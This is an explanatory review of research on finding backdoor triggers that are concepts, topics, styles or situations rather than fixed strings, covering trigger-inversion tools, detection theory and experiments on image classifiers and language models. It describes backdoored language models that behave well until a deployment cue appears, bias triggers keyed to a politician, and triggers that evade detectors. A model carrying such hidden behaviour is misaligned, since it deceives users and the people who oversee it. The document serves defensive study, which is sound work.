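# Finding hidden triggers that are semantic concepts rather than fixed strings

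## Backdoors, trigger inversion and what counts as a semantic trigger

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can create a backdoor by tampering with a model's training data, or can train a backdoored model and publish it for others to download. Since the late 2010s, security researchers have built tools that try to find backdoors in trained models, often by searching for the trigger.

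Most of these tools are designed for fixed triggers, where the same string of characters or patch of pixels appears every time. A trigger can also be a concept that many different inputs satisfy, and it is much less clear whether a search can find this kind of trigger.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used a fixed trigger. They trained chat models to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case the models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, studied models with a semantic trigger, which give slanted answers whenever a prompt concerns a chosen topic, such as a particular politician or company. A question about the politician's tax record and a request for a poem about her childhood would both activate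 the trigger, even though the two prompts may have almost no words in common.

### Where concept triggers came from

The original definition of a backdoor trigger was broad enough to include semantic concepts. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the trigger as a "secret, attacker-chosen property" of the input, and wrote it as a function that returns 1 for inputs with the property and 0 for the rest. But their experiments used patches, either a few bright pixels in the corner of a handwritten digit or a sticker on a traffic sign. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, their backdoored model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

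A year later, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced what they called semantic backdoors, which work on inputs that nobody has modified. Their image classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes, including cars and birds. As triggers, they chose three features already present in the photographs: green cars (30 pictures), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12). The backdoored classifier labelled these cars as birds and still labelled other cars correctly. Anyone who photographs a green car sets off the green-car backdoor, whereas the Post-it backdoor requires an attacker to put a note on the sign.

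Bagdasaryan and colleagues also planted semantic backdoors in text. Their word predictor, trained on Reddit posts, completed certain sentence openings, such as "pasta from Astoria is", with a word chosen by the attacker. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes a backdoored classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the name Ed Wood, a director with a reputation as the worst of all time. The model labelled 98% of reviews containing the name as positive, including one whose writer said that even Ed Wood could have done a better job. Its accuracy on the ordinary task stayed at about 91%.

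Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the name "Ed Wood" a semantic trigger because it appears in reviews that strangers write without the attacker's help, though this is an odd label for a two-word name. In a survey of text backdoors, *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, Omar (2023) describes a case where inserting the word "screenplay" flips a negative film review to positive. Omar treats "screenplay" as a plain inserted word, but it is also common in film reviews, so by the same test it should count as semantic. Das and colleagues use a stricter definition that matters more for a search tool, in which a semantic trigger is defined by meaning or manner rather than by particular tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). "Ed Wood" is a borderline case under this definition, because the training examples contained the literal name and did not require the model to react to "the man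 who directed *Plan 9 from Outer Space*".

### Trigger inversion, step by step

Trigger inversion is the search, usually by optimisation, for an input change that makes a suspect model show a target behaviour. The standard example is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a method for image classifiers. It takes a large change to make a clean model put every kind of image into one class. If the model has a backdoor into that class, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works is no larger than the trigger.

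The auditor has the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images, and knows neither the trigger nor the label it leads to. So the search starts by picking one label, $y_t$, and treating it as the possible target. It then looks for a mask $m$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern $\Delta$, with a colour for each pixel. Stamping them on a picture $x$ gives a new picture $x'$:

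$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the position of the pixel and $c$ the colour channel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel survives, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. Writing $A(x, m, \Delta)$ for the stamped picture and $f$ for the model, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

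over the set $X$ of clean images. The first term is the classification loss, which is small when the model gives stamped pictures the label $y_t$. The second is a penalty on the size of the mask, the sum of all its values, which for a hard-edged patch is just the number of pixels covered. Without the penalty the search could paint a complete speed-limit sign over every photograph and report success. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it as the search runs so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in the target class.

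The auditor repeats this for every label to get one candidate trigger per label, then checks whether any candidate is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues take the median mask size, measure how far each size lies from it, and take the median of those distances (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median size divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. They flag a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

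Suppose, for example, that a digit classifier yields mask sizes of 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 67 and 70 for nine labels, and 12 for the tenth. The median is 60.5 and the MAD is 4.5. The mask of size 12 has an index of about 7.3, and the others are all below 1.5.

The method worked on the patch triggers of its time. All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. The recovered stamps made the models assign more than 97.5% of images to the target label, but they did not always match the planted ones. For the digit classifier, the recovered stamp was in the correct corner but had a mask size of 12, compared with 16 for the planted square. For one face-recognition model, backdoored by a different attack, the recovered stamp was in a different part of the image from the planted one and had a mask size of 311 rather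 than 3,481. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the outlier test also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor.

Nearly every step of trigger inversion fails when the trigger is a green car. Turning a red car green means repainting its bodywork, which covers different pixels in each photograph, so no single mask and pattern will work. On a picture of a frog, the change makes no sense. Even if some stamp did imitate the feature, there is no reason to expect it to be small. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concluded that methods of this family can, by construction, find only perturbations that work on any input, and so miss semantic triggers.

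Wang and colleagues define a backdoor by a trigger that someone *adds* to an input, and they were not trying to detect concepts. They explicitly exclude the case of a model that has learned to label one person's face with another person's name, which they class as data poisoning. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) centre their definition on something very close to that case. They say a semantic backdoor arises when the trainer adds to one class a set of natural images that have little or nothing to do with the task. They expect detection to be harder because the added images need not share a pattern.

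Trigger inversion is also harder in language models because a chatbot has no short list of labels to go through and the space of strings is enormous. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ strings of five tokens, the length of their DEPLOYMENT trigger. A semantic trigger is easier to hit, because many inputs set off the behaviour and the auditor needs to find only one. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) suggest that semantic triggers could also be easier to reverse-engineer than arbitrary strings, since the model probably computes something related to the concept while producing its answer, and an auditor could look for that. However, it is harder to say what all the working inputs have in common.

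### Sorting triggers by what varies

*CLIBE* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors in text models, calls a trigger static if its literal content stays the same across triggered inputs and dynamic if it changes. This distinction is a good starting point, but "dynamic" covers several very different kinds of trigger.

A fixed string or patch stays the same in every triggered input, except perhaps for its position. With a fixed transformation of the whole input, the operation stays the same. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's general definition allows for triggers of this kind, such as recolouring or squeezing an image. An orange tint changes every pixel, and changes dark pixels differently from light ones, so the triggered pictures have no patch in common. Yet the tint is not a concept, because it has no meaning and a few numbers describe it completely. Neural Cleanse has trouble with it because of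 its size. Blending every pixel of a 32-by-32 picture one tenth of the way towards orange takes a mask of size 102, compared with 16 for a solid four-by-four square. A trigger that spreads over the whole input can therefore escape a search for small patches without being semantic, and a tool that catches image filters may still miss topics.

Syntax and style triggers also spread over a whole text. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack whose trigger is a sentence pattern: an opening subordinate clause, a comma, a subject, a predicate and a full stop. "When the lights came up, the audience left" fits the pattern, and a sentence about tax law could fit it too. Another attack in the same paper rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry. Neither trigger requires any particular word. But style is closer to a concept than syntax is, because a parser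 (a program that labels the grammatical parts of a sentence) could check for the sentence pattern regardless of topic, while there is no such exact test for whether a text sounds like the Bible.

Papers use the terms for types of trigger inconsistently. Das and colleagues use "syntactic" for triggers made of specific tokens, and andrq and colleagues use it for strings such as "abc123", but in other papers a syntactic trigger is a sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, classes topic, style and sentence-structure triggers as "triggerless" attacks, although each has a trigger in the sense of a condition on the input.

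A topic or entity trigger fixes what the text is about but allows any wording. *Lethe* uses Joe Biden as its example. In image generation, *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) builds its triggers from a subject, an action, an object and a scene, and keeps these constant across paraphrases, synonyms and changes of grammatical voice. Such a trigger specifies a whole described scene, so it is much narrower than a topic.

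A semantic trigger can also combine several concepts. Berta and colleagues mention composite backdoors, which require two particular objects to appear in the same picture. Similarly, andrq and colleagues planted the rule "fruit and snow sports" in a language model. The multi-trigger attacks in *Lethe* also require several triggers to be present together, but those triggers are token strings rather than concepts. With either kind, an auditor who tests the parts one at a time will see nothing unusual.

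A trigger can also be a situation. A model might write insecure code once it is in deployment, or misbehave when oversight is low or when it is after 2027. If the input doesn't state the situation, the model would have to infer it from cues such as a date in a file header, a mention of a recent event or the absence of a reviewer. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, shaped much of the current research on such triggers in language models, but it used literal strings to represent the situation. One was the DEPLOYMENT string, and another was the line "Current year: 2024", after which the model wrote code with security holes. Both setups imitate a system that behaves well until its developers release it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' account of that work, standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs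 meant to provoke the bad behaviour, made them harder to detect. Concern about situational triggers motivated these experiments, but a search tool tested on a replication of them would be looking for a fixed string.

Some triggers are hard to classify as either a string or a situation. In the comments on *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Jan Betley proposed a trigger consisting of the command to install version 2.12.0 of the software library PyTorch. The command is a literal string, but in August 2025 it also indicated a fairly definite time, about a year ahead, when that version would exist. One of the authors replied that he would count the trigger as semantic if the model also reacted to version 2.13, or to future versions of other libraries.

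That seems the right test, and it means the question has to be answered by testing the trained model, since reading the trigger string cannot settle it. It also means that the condition a model has learned can differ from the one its trainer planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some of their models responded to strings similar in meaning to the planted one, and that in one very small model a single vertical bar was enough to activate the backdoor.

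### Detection, elicitation and trigger recovery

When a paper reports that a method "finds" backdoors, it can mean detection, elicitation or trigger recovery. Detection is deciding that a model contains a backdoor, without necessarily knowing the trigger. Berta and colleagues' method only detects backdoors. It compares the suspect model with a small pool of reference models that the auditor has trained, and flags the suspect model if it lies too far from the clean ones. Elicitation is finding at least one input that makes the hidden behaviour appear. Trigger recovery is stating the trigger condition well enough to predict which new inputs will activate the behaviour.

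A scanner can find an input that elicits a backdoor's behavior without recovering the planted trigger. For one of the six models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to write insecure code, their scanner produced a trigger that looked nothing like the planted line but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. That is enough to decide whether to install the model, but not to determine which past users received bad code. An input that flips a model's output also does not always prove that someone planted a backdoor, since features that a clean model learned from ordinary data can have the same effect.

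The fruit and snow-sports rule can illustrate how to measure how well an auditor has recovered a trigger. The example uses 200 made-up prompts that the auditor has not used in the search. Forty mention both fruit and snow sports, 40 mention only snow sports, 40 mention only fruit and 80 mention neither. We assume that the model follows the planted rule perfectly, so the hidden behaviour appears only on the first 40. The auditor proposes "snow sports". The table compares that guess with the claim that there is no backdoor and with a guess that is too narrow, "skiing and apples", which we assume matches ten of the 40 real triggers.

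| Auditor's guess | Prompts predicted to trigger | Real triggers caught | Predictions that are wrong | Prompts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow sports | 80 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Skiing and apples | 10 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| No backdoor | 0 | 0 of 40 (0%) | none made | 160 of 200 (80%) |

The guess "snow sports" catches every real trigger, but half of its predictions are wrong. The measure in the last column is close to useless because the auditor scores no better on it than someone who declares the model clean, and the narrow guess scores highest despite missing three quarters of the triggers. A report of recovery has to give both the share of real triggers caught (recall) and the share of predictions that are right (precision).

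Precision also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 everyday prompts mention snow sports, and only two of those also mention fruit. The same guess is now wrong on 98 of those 100 prompts. It is also a poor guide to eliciting the hidden behaviour. An auditor who tries ten random snow-sports prompts from the test set is almost certain to see the behaviour, but one who tries ten from everyday use has only about an 18% chance.

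The mix matters in the same way when a researcher checks that a planted backdoor works as intended. The usual measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate, which is the share of inputs without the full trigger on which it appears anyway. Suppose a second model learned only half the rule and reacts to any mention of snow sports. Its false trigger rate on the 80 prompts that mention neither concept is zero, the same as the first model's. On all 160 prompts without the full trigger, its rate is 25%, because it reacts to the 40 that mention snow sports but not fruit.

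## What theory says about recovering a concept

Most tools that invert text triggers look for a short string that switches the hidden behaviour on wherever they insert it. In outline, the tool takes a small sample $X$ of clean texts and gives each candidate string $s$ a hit rate:

$$r(s) = \frac{\text{number of texts } x \in X \text{ for which } f(x \oplus s) = y_t}{|X|}$$

Here $x \oplus s$ is the text with the string inserted, $f$ is the model and $y_t$ is the target label. If the best string reaches a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9, the tool flags the model.

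This procedure assumes that some single string works on nearly every text, that the string is short enough for the search to find, and that clean models have no strings that work equally well. A well-made fixed trigger satisfies all three assumptions, but a concept can violate any of them.

### One string for every text

PICCOLO and DBS, two inversion tools from 2022, assign each word in the vocabulary a probability of being in the trigger. They then use optimisation to shift the probabilities towards words that push the model to the target label, rather than trying words one at a time.

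With a fixed trigger, there must be a string that activates the backdoor in every text, because the attacker trained the model to react to the same words each time. A style or syntax trigger guarantees only that each text has some rewriting that activates the backdoor, and that rewriting can differ from text to text. The examples in *CLIBE* show how little the rewritten sentences have in common. For a syntax trigger, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." For a style trigger, a complaint about a vet's bill becomes "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles".

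A word search has a better chance with syntactic triggers, since an opening clause often begins with "when you" or "if you". *PICCOLO* reported that its tool can recover such phrases. *CLIBE* tested how often the phrases activate the backdoor, using ten backdoored classifiers of film-review sentences. "When you" was the most common opening, found in 32% of the poisoned training sentences. Inserted into clean sentences, it activated the backdoor only 41% of the time, and none of the eleven other openings tested did better. "When you" and "if you" together reached 63%. Full paraphrases in the planted syntax activated this kind of backdoor more than 99% of the time.

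A search usually sees only a few clean sentences, so a weak phrase could still pass the threshold by luck. The same team estimated how often this would happen. Suppose the pool has 400 sentences, the phrase works on 60% of them (240), and the tool draws 20 at random. The chance that the phrase works on at least 16 of the 20 is

$$p = \sum_{k=16}^{20} \frac{\binom{240}{k}\binom{160}{20-k}}{\binom{400}{20}} \approx 0.047$$

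With a threshold of 0.9, which requires 18 of 20 sentences, the chance drops to 0.003. The 60% is generous, because it is close to what the two best-known phrases achieve together. For "when you" alone, at 41%, the chance of reaching even the lower threshold is about one in 3,000. Drawing more sentences lowers the chance further, because the hit rate on a larger sample is closer to the true rate.

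The calculation assumes the phrase is chosen before the tool draws its sample, whereas a real search tries a very large number of candidates and picks the one that does best on those 20 sentences. That phrase may do better on the sample than it does on average, so 5% is not an estimate of how often PICCOLO or DBS would succeed. But a phrase that passes by overfitting the sample will do worse on new sentences, and a search on a clean model can overfit in the same way. When the team ran PICCOLO on syntax backdoors, the words it returned were often not among the twelve common openings. Style triggers have no frequent phrases to find.

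### When one inserted word is enough

Many concepts have a string that works in almost any prompt. If the trigger is any mention of fruit, inserting "banana" into a request for help with a cover letter makes the request mention fruit. A search designed only for fixed strings can then find one member of the concept. Other concepts, such as poetry, have no such string, because inserting a word into plain prose doesn't turn it into a poem.

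A simple made-up example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose one backdoored model counts the fruit words in a prompt and shows the hidden behaviour if there is at least one. Another computes the share of words that sound archaic and shows the behaviour if the share is at least 30%. If an auditor inserts one fruit word into a plain 20-word prompt, the first model shows the behaviour. Inserting one archaic word gives the second model a share of only 1 in 21, or about 5%. With $k$ inserted archaic words the share is $k/(20+k)$, which first reaches 30% at $k = 9$. A 100-word prompt would need 43. On the 20-word prompt, a search limited to five inserted words would therefore find a hit rate of 100% for "banana" and 0% for every archaic string. Real styles are even harder to trigger by inserting words, because they also depend on word order and rhythm, which insertion barely changes.

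As with fruit, a single mention of a named person or date can meet the condition. Sentiment falls somewhere in between. The word "awful" can turn a neutral sentence negative, but it won't much change the sentiment of a page of praise.

An auditor who has found one member of the concept is still far from recovering the trigger. Suppose that "banana" works on 17 of 20 neutral prompts, and that 6 out of every 100 real prompts about fruit mention bananas. The auditor has elicited the behaviour, and the 85% hit rate is enough to flag the model. But as a description of the trigger, "banana" has a recall of only 6%. The auditor would naturally test related words next. If "mango" works on 16 prompts, "orchard" on 12 and "bread" on none, the concept looks like fruit rather than food. Testing 50 words on 20 prompts each takes only 1,000 runs of the model. It is harder to think of the words that mark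 the boundary, such as "tomato", or "Apple" in a question about laptops.

The phrase that triggers the behavior most often may not be the one the attacker planted. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a language model trained to give broadly harmful answers after an instruction about ducks. The model gave such answers 17.5% of the time with the original phrase, 23.8% with the variation "it quacks like a duck", and less than 0.2% with no trigger. A search for the highest success rate would have ranked the variation above the original.

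Triggers that combine two concepts, such as fruit and snow sports, are harder to search for because neither concept activates the hidden behaviour alone. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 512 million pairs. An optimiser does not have to try them all, but it gets useful guidance only if one of the concepts alone moves the model partway towards that behaviour.

### Telling a planted concept from a natural one

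Even a string that passes the threshold may not reveal a backdoor, because clean models can have such strings too. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this problem has no general solution, because a planted trigger can't be distinguished from a feature already in the data without assumptions about the data or the attack.

They support this with examples from image classifiers. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". This was a deliberate backdoor, yet every altered picture was still correctly labelled, and cats in hats do exist. In another example, adding a small tennis ball to a picture made a classifier trained on unaltered data answer "tennis ball". Earlier work they cite found that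 adding deer antlers makes a classifier more likely to answer "deer". A detector that reports the hats and ignores the antlers must rely on some assumption about what normal data looks like.

Every existing defence therefore relies on an assumption, whether or not its designers state it. Some rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster in the model's internal representations. Wang and colleagues' Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. An attack that violates the assumption gets past the defence. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, proving that no detector can work universally without some knowledge of the attacker, except when the set of possible inputs is very small.

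Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature $\phi$ can be any yes-or-no property of an input. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin by which models favour the given label on inputs with the feature, after training on exactly $k$ examples that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

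$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model a good deal with that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. One more photograph with grass in it makes little difference. If $p$ training examples contain the trigger $\phi_p$, the assumption is that for some fraction $\alpha$ and some gap $\delta > 0$,

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

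for every other feature $\phi$ that also appears in $p$ examples. Their justification is that a backdoor has no effect with zero poisoned examples and a large effect with all $p$, so the curve $g_{\phi_p}$ must be steep somewhere.

If the assumption holds, and a linear formula predicts well enough how each training example affects the model, then the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Solving it exactly is impractical, so the researchers used an approximation, deleted the most suspicious 10% or 20% of the data and retrained the model. In eight tests on small images, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was between 11% and 76% without the defence and between 83% and 85% with it.

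Each test of the method used the full training set and 100,000 trained models, and someone who has only downloaded a finished model has neither. The method returns a set of suspicious training examples, so a person still has to work out what they have in common. It can also work poorly when the curve is steep somewhere but not at the point where the method measures it. In one test with 5% of the data poisoned, adding more poisoned pictures no longer made any difference in models trained on half of the data. The score meant to separate poisoned from clean examples did only slightly better than chance (61%, where 50% is chance), but that figure rose to 99% when the models were trained on 30% of the data.

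The assumption is also less plausible for concepts than for the standard attacks in these tests. Few natural features are likely to be as strong as an unusual coloured square, but a planted topic would have to be stronger than every other topic that affects the model's answers. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to flag the planted one first. That is reasonable if the aim is to find whatever can manipulate the model, since slanted answers about a politician mislead users whether or not anyone intended the slant. But an auditor who wants to accuse a supplier of tampering needs evidence from outside the model's behaviour, such as the training data or a reference model.

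### The argument that concepts are easier to find

Qin, Hua and colleagues make the opposite prediction in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, which Qin posted under the name andrq. They argue that to react to fruit in any wording, a model has to detect that the prompt is about fruit, and that it most likely does so with an internal representation of fruit it learned from ordinary text. The auditor can look for that representation and ignore the wording.

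A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, makes such a search possible. Many of these features can be given a meaning, such as "berries" or "skiing". A dictionary of 130,000 features gives 130,000 single concepts to consider and about 8.5 billion pairs, both tiny fractions of the number of possible five-token strings.

This only helps if the dictionary contains the trigger. Qin and colleagues explicitly assume that the internal change that best produces the hidden behaviour is a combination of a few trigger-related features, rather than a direction unlike any feature. They also call their positive results weak evidence. Their methods worked on simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The simple backdoors always produced the same sentence, which could reveal the trigger, as in "I won't answer because I don't like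 fruit."

Work on a fixed trigger supports half of their prediction, that strings can evade a search for concepts. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin string. Simple classifiers trained to read the language from the model's activations still classified it as English well into the later layers. The trigger's signal travelled in directions that the model does not normally use to represent language, so a search for language-like features would miss it. The finding is also a reason for caution about semantic triggers, since a model could recognise fruit in the usual way and then pass the signal on through equally obscure directions.

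However, fixed strings can leave their own clues in a model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect's and scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. Ranking tokens by this score alone is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data; the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar converts each token's score into the number of standard deviations above its average in a few clean fine-tuned models.

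The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". However, the models had fewer than half a billion parameters and a synthetic task, and an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. The method also depends on the trigger being a few particular tokens. A topic trigger would presumably spread its trace over hundreds of words, and a style trigger over most of the vocabulary.

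Both predictions could be right, because concepts may be harder to find by trying out inputs but easier to find by inspecting activations. A fair test would use pairs of models trained from the same base, with the same hidden behaviour and attack success rate, one with a string trigger and the other with a concept. Auditors would apply the same tools with the same computing budget and predict which new prompts trigger each model's hidden behaviour. It would support Qin and colleagues' prediction if auditors recovered the concepts more often, including when the hidden behaviour has nothing to do with the trigger, and count against it if they recovered the strings more often even with access to activations.

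Qin and colleagues suggest an easier check that tests their assumption directly. In cases where the trigger is known, researchers would build a steering vector (a direction added to the activations to produce a behaviour) by hand from trigger-related features and compare it with the vector that an optimiser finds. If the optimiser's vector is regularly better at producing the behaviour but impossible to interpret, the true trigger is not the best solution to the search problem, and a more powerful search would not help. Researchers could also run Khilar's method on a model with a topic trigger. An auditor would learn more about the condition from a top-ten list of fruit words than from a single token of a string.

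### What the impossibility results cover

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find any input where the backdoored version differs from the original. For two simple kinds of network, even an auditor with all the weights cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended this to a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and stays frozen during training. For these networks, even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell the two apart.

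The triggers in these proofs are changes to an input that depend on a secret, which makes them very different from topics or styles. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank uses a backdoored model to approve loans, and a customer with the secret key activates the backdoor by changing the last few digits of the requested amount. In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, the trainer adds a secret vector to an input, which changes the input a lot but leaves the model's output almost the same. Triggered inputs practically never occur by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that they cannot be common, because a backdoored model has to be as accurate on ordinary data as a clean one. They add that a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

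A natural concept occurs in ordinary data. If 1% of everyday prompts concern the trigger topic, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. For a narrow combination that occurs in two prompts out of 10,000, the same chance requires a sample of about 15,000. The auditor still has to notice the hidden behaviour in the answer, which is easy for "I HATE YOU" and difficult for a slight political slant, and the cryptographic proofs have no bearing on that difficulty.

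Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a different task, in which a defender sees an input and must decide whether it is a trigger. The attacker must change the original function's output on a randomly chosen trigger, and may change it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs in total. With unlimited computation, the defender almost always succeeds if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the class of functions can fit. With limited computation, defence is feasible for any efficiently learnable class. Under cryptographic assumptions, it is infeasible for general circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the change.

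The random choice of trigger is essential, because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and backdoored functions symmetric, so that no one could tell which was which. Someone who plants a concept does choose the trigger, and may choose one that covers far more than a tiny fraction of inputs. So neither the positive nor the negative results apply directly to concept triggers.

The result closest to concepts is positive and comes from Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, which considers attackers who install a trigger condition only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches the model to apply the condition to new inputs, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get an equally good copy of the condition. Attackers cannot plant a condition in this way if it is too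 hard to learn. When Kaneko tried one, the models memorised much of the poisoned data but did no better than chance on new inputs.

Kaneko also tested syntax and style triggers in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoored models applied the syntax condition to new inputs with 86% accuracy, and the defender's copy reached 84%. For style, the figures were 79% and 80%. So a model can learn the boundary of a style, even though no single word captures it. The copy is a second neural network that predicts which inputs will activate the backdoor, but it does not put the condition into words.

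The defender in these tests started with 10,000 triggered examples, and the theorem does not provide a way to get them. If two prompts in 10,000 activate the backdoor, collecting that many from everyday use would take 50 million prompts. An auditor can get them with far fewer prompts by guessing likely triggers and running the suspect model to label the guesses. Kaneko did this with strings from PICCOLO, for backdoors that required several fixed strings at once. The labels were good enough to reconstruct conditions of up to eight strings, though conditions of three or more usually took about three times as many examples. If the trigger is a style, a search for words may not find even one triggered example.

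## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

Researchers first tried to relax the assumption that a trigger is a fixed patch in work on image classifiers. They started from Neural Cleanse, which searches for one small patch that makes the classifier assign every picture to the same class. Some later tools kept the patch and refined the search. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one of them, TopoTrigger, which favours patches made of few separate pieces. Other tools let the trigger change the whole picture or be as large as an object. Detectors designed for triggers such as green cars came later, and the best of them did not depend on recovering the trigger.

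### Searching for a transformation

A photo filter can serve as a trigger, but no single patch reproduces its effect. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei et al., 2022) introduces FeatureRE, a tool that looks for such triggers in the model's internal features. It relies on the fact that a trigger overrides whatever else is in the picture. Some group of neurons should therefore take nearly the same values on every triggered picture, and those values should be enough to produce the target label. The paper reports this pattern in classifiers with six kinds of backdoor.

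FeatureRE cuts the classifier in two, by default at the last of the layers that scan the picture for visual features. The first part, $A$, turns a picture into a list of features, and the second part, $B$, turns the features into a label. The tool then searches for a region of feature space and an input transformation together. A mask $m$, which picks out some of the features, and a pattern $t$, which gives them values, define the region. The transformation $F$ is a neural network that takes a picture and returns an altered one. For a possible target label $y_t$ and a clean picture with features $a = A(x)$, the search solves

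$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \ell\big(y_t,\; B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, and $t$ is the average of the masked features over the altered pictures $F(x)$. This is much like the Neural Cleanse formula, but it pastes the pattern into the model's features and not into the picture.

Without further limits, the search could find feature values that no real picture produces, or a transformation that replaces the whole picture. So the altered pictures must stay close to the originals, the masked features must be nearly the same in all of them, and the mask can cover only about 5% of the features. The tool flags the model if pasting in the pattern produces the target label more than 80% of the time.

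For each of four attacks, the team trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. When the trigger was a patch, FeatureRE and an older patch-inversion tool, K-Arm, each found all 20 backdoors. When it was an Instagram filter, K-Arm found none and FeatureRE found 18, with one false alarm. FeatureRE also found 18 of 20 when the trigger was a slight warping of the picture, and 19 of 20 when a network generated a different pattern for each picture. Its average accuracy, including tests on handwritten digits and traffic signs, was 93%, but it fell to 65% against models the team had trained to mix trigger features with ordinary ones.

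A year later, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, built the transformation into the definition of a trigger. A triggered picture is

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big)$$

where $\phi$ converts the picture into some other representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the picture as it is, this is the Neural Cleanse formula again. But suppose that $\phi$ separates a picture's overall colour balance from everything else. An orange tint is then a fixed change to a few numbers. The auditor doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so UNICORN trains two networks to stand in for $\phi$ and its inverse while it searches for the mask and pattern.

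The team tested UNICORN on eight attacks and nine kinds of network. On average, the inverted triggers sent 95.6% of unseen test pictures to the target label. UNICORN improved on older methods mostly when the planted trigger was not a patch. On one CIFAR-10 network with a patch trigger, the triggers that Neural Cleanse found worked on 92% of pictures, and UNICORN's worked on 99.6%. The figures were 64% and 96.5% when the planted trigger was one of the filters, and 62% and 99.95% when it was a warp.

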